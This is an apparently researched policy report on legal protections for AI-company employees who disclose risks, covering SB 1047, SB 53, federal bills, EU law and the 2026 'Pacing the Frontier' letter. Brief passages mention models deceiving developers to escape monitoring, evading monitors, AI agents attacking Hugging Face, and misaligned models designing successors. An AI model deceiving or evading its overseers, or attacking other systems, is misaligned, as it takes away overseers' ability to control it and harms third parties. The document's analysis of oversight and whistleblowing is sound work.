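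OpenAI maintained that its staff already had whistleblower protection. When The Markup asked about Kokotajlo's claims, shortly before he and Saunders wrote their letter, a spokesperson said that company policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. Outsiders could not check this until October, when OpenAI published the policy. The company could also change its policy on its own, which it could not do with a law. OpenAI did not drop its opposition to the bill, and Axios still listed it as an opponent on 9 September.

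### What 113 signatures can show

By then both chambers had passed the bill, and it was awaiting Newsom's decision. In a statement published that day, current and former employees of AI companies told him that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". Their two examples, wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, were also among the critical harms in the bill. They thought companies could reasonably test for such dangers and put safeguards in place. The passages that Axios and Tech.co quote contain no test results or incidents, so the claim about risk relied on readers trusting the employees.

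Some of the signatories had considerable standing, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI. Of the 113 people who had signed at publication, 37 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta and were contradicting their employer. Others, such as Olah, broadly agreed with theirs.

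Some staff at three opposing companies disagreed with their employer strongly enough to sign, but the number of signatories can't show how common their view was. The 15 who signed at OpenAI were probably no more than 2 per cent of its staff, but the rest did not necessarily oppose the bill.

It would help to know how many people the organisers approached. If they asked 50 people at OpenAI and 15 agreed to sign, 30 per cent of those asked supported the bill and were willing to say so. If 700 people saw the text, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. Even 30 per cent would not be a reliable estimate of support among all staff, because organisers naturally start with colleagues they expect to agree. Opponents also could not record their view by signing a statement of support. An anonymous survey of all staff would have measured opinion much better.

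Newsom could learn from the letter that some people who build AI models considered testing feasible, even if most staff did not sign it. But he had no reason to conclude that a typical engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind wanted him to sign the bill.

### The case against the bill

Much of the opposition was about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Meta, which gives away its Llama models, argued that developers would stop giving models away if the law could hold them responsible for what others did with their code. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, also opposed the bill.

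The Assembly committee favoured the bill but saw a problem with holding developers responsible for modified copies of their models. Under the version it examined, the original developer stayed responsible until someone had trained the copy further, using nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much tampering, because much less can change how a model behaves. It cited OpenAI's claim that behaviour starts to shift after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that GPT-4 had learned from 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

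Legislators then softened the duty. The June version of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, but the final version required only "reasonable care". It also excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed, and limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. After these changes, it was an exaggeration to say that developers would be responsible for anything a stranger did. But a company giving away a powerful model would still have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

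Start-ups and trade groups mostly warned of economic damage. More than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator signed a letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), sent by the software industry association SIIA and other groups, added that the bill would weaken national security. Another coalition wrote in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that the bill would do "nothing to advance California's lead in AI".

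Prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. Lofgren wrote to Wiener as the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024). OpenAI's letter quotes her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

The $100 million threshold weakens the argument about small businesses, since few start-ups could spend that much on training a model. Start-ups could still have been harmed if large companies stopped releasing the open models they build on. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it required no licence to train or release a model. The letter strongly endorsed the whistleblower protections, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development. Lawrence Lessig had represented the "right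 to warn" signatories, so he was not a neutral judge of those accounts.

Hardly any of the opposition concerned the whistleblower provisions. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them, even in long letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on them. The companies may have had no objection or seen no advantage in publicly opposing protection for their own staff.

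Anthropic took a middle position. It first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, for example by dropping a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, which the final text omitted. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some parts still seemed "concerning or ambiguous" but that others could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks. Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked some of Anthropic's changes, but they cited the company as a good example because it had stated its objections, asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial overall. But The Nation (2024) reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

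Some critics objected to the bill's whole approach. They thought fear of human extinction was leading legislators to punish model developers instead of regulating particular uses, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom gave similar reasons for his veto.

### Did the veto answer the staff?

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with much of what the employees had said. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and that developers had to adopt safety protocols. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

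He objected that the bill covered only the largest, most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

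According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained on X that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. But the governor's point about smaller models has some merit. From 2027, state officials could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum cost for a newly trained model. The main safety rules would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, though the veto meant they never took effect for models of any size.

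Newsom's point about high-risk settings does not address the staff's fears. The same general-purpose model can summarise one person's emails and help another plan a cyberattack, so its everyday use is a poor guide to the damage it could do. Employees wanted companies to test a model's capabilities before anyone used it.

Newsom did not dispute that such tests were feasible, the question employees knew most about, and he did not mention whistleblowers. His complaint about smaller models hardly applied to the whistleblower provisions, because staff at a company that trained a covered model could have reported danger from a model of any size. A California governor cannot sign only part of a bill like this one, so his veto also blocked those provisions.

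The staff may never have had much chance of persuading Newsom. At an AI symposium in May, he had said it was important to respond to inventors such as Hinton who wanted regulation, but he also warned legislators that the state could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much.

### What reached later laws

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working on new safeguards with Fei-Fei Li and other experts, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li was one of the bill's best-known academic opponents.

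The working group he convened produced a report, which Wiener drew on for SB 53, the frontier AI law California adopted in 2025. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, said in a coalition letter that SB 53 was based on the working group's recommendations. On the California State Senate website, Wiener's office also connected the bill to the report. An analysis for the California Legislature lists whistleblower protections among SB 53's provisions.

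The June 2024 letter may therefore have influenced current law. A committee quoted the letter and asked for stronger whistleblower provisions, Wiener put them into SB 1047, and his next bill on the subject, SB 53, also had whistleblower provisions. Only the first part of this sequence is well documented. Wiener could have included such protections in SB 53 for other reasons, including that the companies had barely objected to them in SB 1047.

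The public record contains even less evidence of gains from the August and September letters. Newsom did not mention them in his veto message, and no legislator is known to have changed a vote or a clause because of them. Saunders testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "insiders' perspectives" on 17 September, less than four weeks after writing to Newsom. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes companies raising billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence. The senators could just as well have invited him because of the June letter, which he had also signed.

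Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Saunders and Kokotajlo had defended SB 1047 in much the same way, but the Assembly committee and the four professors had made similar arguments before them.

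## Which laws now protect AI employees who disclose risks?

California's SB 53 protects AI safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI safety rules, to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. In the United States, an employee who takes confidential evidence to a journalist or an outside evaluator has almost no protection. EU law sometimes protects people who go public, mainly when they expose a breach of the law.

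### Whom SB 53 covers

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

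California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects only covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by the theft of a model or by losing control of one. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

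The definition depends on what a person is responsible for, not on what they know. It clearly includes someone who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons and excludes someone who maintains the billing system. A researcher who trains models and notices that one is evading its monitors is a harder case, and might fall outside the definition even with the best evidence in the company.

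SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers, but SB 53 covers only employees. It also doesn't mention former employees, who have done much of the public criticism so far.

### What they may report

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the company doesn't have to have broken any law. In 2024, the "right to warn" signatories said this protection was missing.

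The bar for a catastrophe is high. There must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. A fall in the value of someone's shares does not count. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
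- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A tester who reasonably believes that a model could help someone release a deadly pathogen can therefore report it before anyone is hurt. This part of the law covers all of the company's general-purpose models, not just its largest. But this ground doesn't apply if the tester's worry is that a chatbot harms people one at a time by giving bad medical advice, however many people it harms.

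SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many serious complaints. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns were unrelated. Whatever the reason, a concern about child safety would not normally meet SB 53's definition.

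The second ground is a violation of SB 53's safety rules. A company with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model.

In 2024, Jacob Hilton described a hypothetical case in which OpenAI broke its own voluntary testing rules. Breaking such a promise is now illegal if it is in the framework that a large company publishes under SB 53, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

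A promise made only in an internal plan or another policy may not count. The company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who learns that managers have weakened a test would need to check whether they broke the framework or changed it.

### Where a report can go

Protection also depends on who receives the report. Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. A company may not use a contract or policy, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent any of these reports.

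The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to collect reports of safety incidents from companies and the public. A cautious employee would tell the attorney general, who can pass the report on. Employee reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so people outside government may hear little about them. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual, anonymous summary of the reports their office has reviewed.

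SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an internal process for anonymous reports. It keeps SB 1047's requirements that developers update the person who made a report every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors whom the reports don't accuse. OpenAI's published procedure for safety concerns had no deadlines, but the law now sets them for the most serious concerns, and the company cannot relax them.

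The process has two weaknesses. The law doesn't specify how a company must protect anonymity, while the "right to warn" signatories wanted employees to be able to verify it. And an employee needs only a good-faith belief that something is wrong to use the process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reported a mistaken theory could therefore have less protection than they had assumed if a manager worked out who sent the report.

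Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending a written one every year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed this duty and the protection for internal reports, though she viewed the whistleblower provisions overall unfavorably.

### What happens if the company retaliates

Suppose a tester reports a dangerous model and loses her job two weeks later in what the company calls a reorganisation. To win in court, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the only reason. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

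Employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for raising concerns. The company has the personnel records and knows how it chose whom to dismiss, so requiring the company to explain the decision is fairer than requiring the employee to disprove every explanation.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one giving her back her job. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues out of reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. However, under the state's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, a temporary order can't prevent discipline for unrelated conduct. For example, the company could still try to dismiss her for copying thousands of files that had nothing to do with her report.

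If an employee sues under SB 53 and wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. But the law sets no fixed award for lost wages, and its $1 million penalty applies to breaches of the safety rules, not to retaliation.

### The wider state laws

Employees whom SB 53 leaves out can often rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. Smith (2026), a guide by a California employment lawyer, explains that section 1102.5 applies to almost every employer in the state and to reports about almost any law. The section also protects people who refuse to do something illegal. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection for employees who report breaches of its rules but don't meet its narrow definition of a covered employee.

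Section 1102.5 would protect a product engineer who told the attorney general that her company had ignored its published framework, even though assessing risk isn't her job. It would not protect her if she reported a danger that broke no law. Only covered employees are protected when they report such a danger, which is the main practical difference between the two laws.

Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) says that an employer that violates section 1102.5 owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000, and may have to pay the employee's legal fees. The penalty is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so the damages and publicity are probably a stronger deterrent. Most employees have only one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation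 and Discrimination*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates frontier AI companies, but it does not appear to include an employee protection like SB 53's. New York employees have less need of one because Section 740 of the state's general labour law already protects current and former employees, as well as independent contractors, who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to make a good-faith effort to alert their employer before going to a public body.

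Illinois has a similar general law. Since 2025, it has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers that may be legal. Employees there can use it whether or not SB 315, the state's new frontier AI law, protects them separately. On paper, an ordinary engineer in New York or Chicago may therefore be freer to report a lawful danger than one in San Francisco, where most of these companies are based.

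Other states may follow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have protected AI employees who disclose problems, but he plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### Federal rules written for other purposes

Federal law protects AI employees mostly when a safety problem is also a financial one. The SEC rule cited in the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency. It applies to private companies too, and in 2023 the SEC enforced it against one, the energy company Monolith Resources. But the report must concern a possible breach of securities law. A researcher might have such a case if her company told investors that it tested every model before release and she knew it didn't.

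The strongest federal protection for financial whistleblowers against retaliation includes double back pay, but since a 2018 Supreme Court decision it has covered only people who report to the SEC. Someone who tells only their manager about misleading statements to investors does not qualify.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives employees of listed companies additional protection if they report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It covers employees of Google, Meta and, now that it is listed, Anthropic. It generally doesn't cover OpenAI's employees while the company remains private. A skipped safety test would fall under this law only if it was part of a fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

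SB 53's narrow definition of a protected employee could cause disputes like those over section 806. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that two senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 section 806 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees.

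A company that can't punish an employee for reporting might still sue over trade secrets in the report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

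An employee could therefore give the attorney general test results from an unreleased model if the results showed that the company had broken its published framework. The immunity is less certain when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't cover giving the results to a newspaper. It also doesn't stop an employer from firing the employee, who usually needs the protection of a whistleblower law as well.

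### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who disclose risks to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a supervisor.

Under the bill, AI employees could report three kinds of problem. The first is a breach of federal law connected with AI. The second is a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, which in the House text includes theft by foreign entities. The third is a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

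That last phrase could leave some employees unprotected. Suppose an employee tells her manager that a model can evade its monitors. The manager schedules a review for the next quarter, and the company fires her when she writes to her senator. Gitau and colleagues warn that the company could argue that the review was an appropriate response and that the bill therefore never protected her. They want Congress to delete the phrase, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains.

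The remedies would be better than SB 53's in some respects. A court could order the company to reinstate the employee and pay double her lost wages with interest, plus other losses and legal costs. She could bring a claim up to six years after the retaliation, or later in some cases. The company could not make her waive these rights in a contract, or use a clause signed before the dispute to force her claim into private arbitration.

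But $600,000 might be much less than she lost. Equity can be worth more than salary at these companies, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity that an employee had not yet earned when dismissed. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to count this equity as back pay explicitly. They also propose protecting immigration status, since an engineer on a common type of work visa may have only 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job.

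The biggest gap concerns outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may discover that an AI company reported only its favourable results. If the organisation works with the company through an unpaid partnership, the researcher is neither the company's employee nor its contractor, so the bill wouldn't protect them from the company. The gap will matter more if companies keep their promises to give outside evaluators permanent access.

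The bill also does not cover reports of state law violations. Someone who reported that a company had violated SB 53 would not qualify for protection on that ground alone, but might if they could also show that the company had failed to respond to a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues support the bill and campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, so they have an interest in finding gaps, but these gaps follow from the bill's definitions.

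In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Supporters could reintroduce it, and Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, will be a new ally in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among his proposals.

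### Protection in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports about breaches of the Act. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and contractors' staff. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities.

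The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce the severe risks they find and report serious incidents. An employee could report a company's failure to meet any of these requirements. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly breaking it, such as running a required test in a way that could not detect the danger. It does not give employees a general right to report any danger they think the law should have addressed.

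In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online reporting tool run by its AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. People with a professional connection to such a company can use it to send documents anonymously in any official EU language. They can check on progress and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. Staff in San Francisco could probably use it too, but that would not give them European employment rights.

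The directive differs from American law most on public disclosure. People can go to the press if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go sooner if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. If the employer punishes them, a court presumes it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

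This is close to what the "right to warn" signatories asked companies to promise, except that the disclosure has to concern a breach. It also answers part of Joshua Achiam's objection to their letter, since the employee's own sense of urgency isn't enough and a court can later ask whether the belief was reasonable.

### An employee learns that a company skipped a test

In a hypothetical case, a large AI company in San Francisco has published a framework under SB 53 promising to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An employee who runs these tests discovers that managers released a model without testing it, and she has emails that prove it.

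An employee reporting a violation of SB 53 can safely start with her manager, because he has authority over her. She should probably report it in writing, so that the company can't later deny knowing about it. Complaining to a friend on another team would not have the same protection unless the friend also handled these risks and had authority to investigate or correct the problem.

She can send the emails to the state attorney general if her manager does nothing, or without trying her manager first. SB 53 forbids the company from punishing her or enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop her, and the trade-secret immunity covers confidential details in the emails. She would be wise to send only what is relevant, and she can show the material to a lawyer in confidence beforehand.

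Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her if she shares the emails with an independent evaluator, because an evaluator isn't a government authority and has no authority over her. This is true even if the company has hired the same evaluator to test other models, unless it has authorised her to share this kind of information. An evaluator might understand the emails better than a state official would. She could ask the evaluator a general question that reveals nothing confidential, but the evaluator might then be unable to tell whether she is right.

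A journalist could put more pressure on the company than any of them, but her legal position is worst if she goes to one. None of the American whistleblower laws described above protects her for giving a journalist the emails. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breach of contract. She would still be protected from punishment for her earlier report to the attorney general, but the leak would give the company a strong, separate reason to dismiss her.

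Her position would change with her job and location, as the table shows. It assumes that the test was legally required where she works.

| Person who discovers the skipped test | Tells a manager | Tells the authorities | Tells an outside evaluator | Tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tester in California | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 | Not protected | Not protected |
| Product engineer in California | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected | Not protected |
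| Self-employed contractor in California | No clear protection | Trade-secret immunity only | Not protected | Not protected |
| Employee in New York | Protected by section 740 | Protected by section 740, usually after alerting the employer | Not protected | Not protected |
| Employee in the EU | Protected by the directive | Protected by the directive | No clear protection | Protected if the conditions for going public apply |

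The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring in 2026 may have had protection for those emails, if they reasonably feared a catastrophe or knew of a breach. Their later conversation with The New York Times almost certainly had none under these laws. (Employees who act together over their working conditions have separate rights under labour law.)

### Would federal pre-emption weaken these rights?

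Congress can override state laws (pre-emption). By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. By the end of November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from the Trump administration and none was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but did not repeal any.

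The bills in Congress mostly target parts of the state laws other than employee protection. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, none of which is employee protection: telling the public about risks, submitting to outside audits and reporting incidents. Section 113 of the discussion draft behind the bill, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have added a federal ban on retaliation.

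Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, would also override state rules in the same three areas and require AI companies to maintain whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft let states keep addressing "whistleblower laws", in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

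Critics described the bill much more harshly. One critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* said it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Wiblin said it would retroactively kill most of the states' flagship AI laws. Both sides can be right, because most of SB 53 concerns public frameworks and incident reports, which the draft would override, while the whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code that the draft would apparently leave alone.

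Yet those rules would protect employees less, even with their wording unchanged, if Congress overrode the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53 lets employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's own safety rules. Without that duty, the employee who discovered the skipped test might no longer have a breach to report. She would have to show that she reasonably believed the model posed a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to prove from a few emails than a skipped test is.

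A bill that pre-empts state law can reduce whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 would partly fill the gap, because it also protects reports of federal violations. If the federal statute required the same test as the state law, an employee could still report that the company had not run it, but she would lose that ground if the federal rule were weaker and left the test out.

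On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a solution, which would change the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption" and so keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Cimino had also promised to revise the pre-emption language in Anthropic's draft, but the changes he named concerned outside evaluators and the ability to shut down models, not the duty to follow a published framework.

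## How did more than a thousand AI employees come to sign "Pacing the Frontier"?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI research as AI systems take over more of it. They could agree in such numbers because they were not yet asking anyone to slow down, and because some of their own executives had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter the same day. Companies and officials have since taken some steps in the direction the signatories wanted, but there is little evidence that the letter caused those steps.

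### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. Society may need time to improve security and oversight, but no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals carry on, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

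Some of them described this automation from experience in comments on the letter. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud no longer wrote his own code, as he had a year earlier. If models do more of the work to build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A misaligned model, whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could then be designing the next one. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that recursive self-improvement worries researchers most when combined with misalignment.

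A government could do everything the letter asks without slowing AI development. Officials could find a reliable way to check how much computing power each company uses for automated research, and agree with other countries on how they would limit it, but they might never set the limit. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, also distinguished between preparing to limit research and actually limiting it in her comment. She thought badly designed pacing could do more harm than good, and wanted people to design it carefully before a crisis.

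Many headlines missed the difference. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) first reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, and only then gave their actual request. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* explained only well below the headline that nobody wanted anything switched off that day. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

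That was true of many signatories, but not all. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to slow the race to survive. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joshua Achiam, who criticized the "right to warn" letter in 2024, hoped that any new controls would not be excessive. We can infer from a signature only that the person wanted the option to exist.

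The word "pace" helped to keep these people together. Mowshowitz considered it one of the letter's most important choices, because it set the request apart from earlier calls for a pause or a shutdown. (Jasmine Wang, a signatory whom OpenAI fired in October, has received credit for the term.)

### How the organisers gathered the signatures

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees circulated the petition inside their companies before publication. Sam Altman said the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety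 slowdown* (2026).

The trigger came a week before publication, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called this an "undeniable warning sign" when he signed. But the concern was older than the attack. Anthropic had argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The letter is about automated research and does not mention Hugging Face. A similar letter might well have appeared without the attack, though probably with fewer signatures.

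On a launch-day copy of the list, 867 of the 1,134 people signed by name, so readers can check most of the list themselves. The other 267 appear only as "Anonymous" beside an employer, and readers have to trust the organisers about them. The organisers evidently knew more about some people than they published. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had decided to display the pseudonym.

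The signatories also include people who are not researchers, such as a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic, a content producer at Meta, and a consultant. Their support counts, but their signatures are weaker evidence of how fast research is moving.

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the evening of publication to 1,224 the next day and 1,293 on the morning of 30 July. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. Most people signed within the first day, and many probably signed before publication, since the organisers described the letter as a statement from "over 1000 employees".

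Anthropic supplied almost half the names, despite having far fewer staff than OpenAI. The researcher Andrew Trask compared signatures with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatories in launch-day copy | Signatories in Trask's count, same evening | LinkedIn headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
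| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | Unknown |
| Others | 18 | Not counted | Not counted | Unknown |

These shares are rough, and Google's is probably wrong. The headcount of 10,219 is far too small for all of Google and seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. The share of DeepMind staff who signed must then be below 1.9 per cent. The 18 signatories from other employers included people at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* adds the French company Mistral. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

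Senior people were much better represented than these percentages suggest. Anthropic's signatories included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Mark Chen, the chief research officer; and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. The organisers put well-known people at the top of the list, and neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is among them, although both had spoken in favour of being able to slow down.

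### What the companies' endorsements changed

Anthropic declared its support for the letter on X on the day of publication. OpenAI told CNN the same day that it agreed the world might need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. After that, employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer and had little reason to fear punishment.

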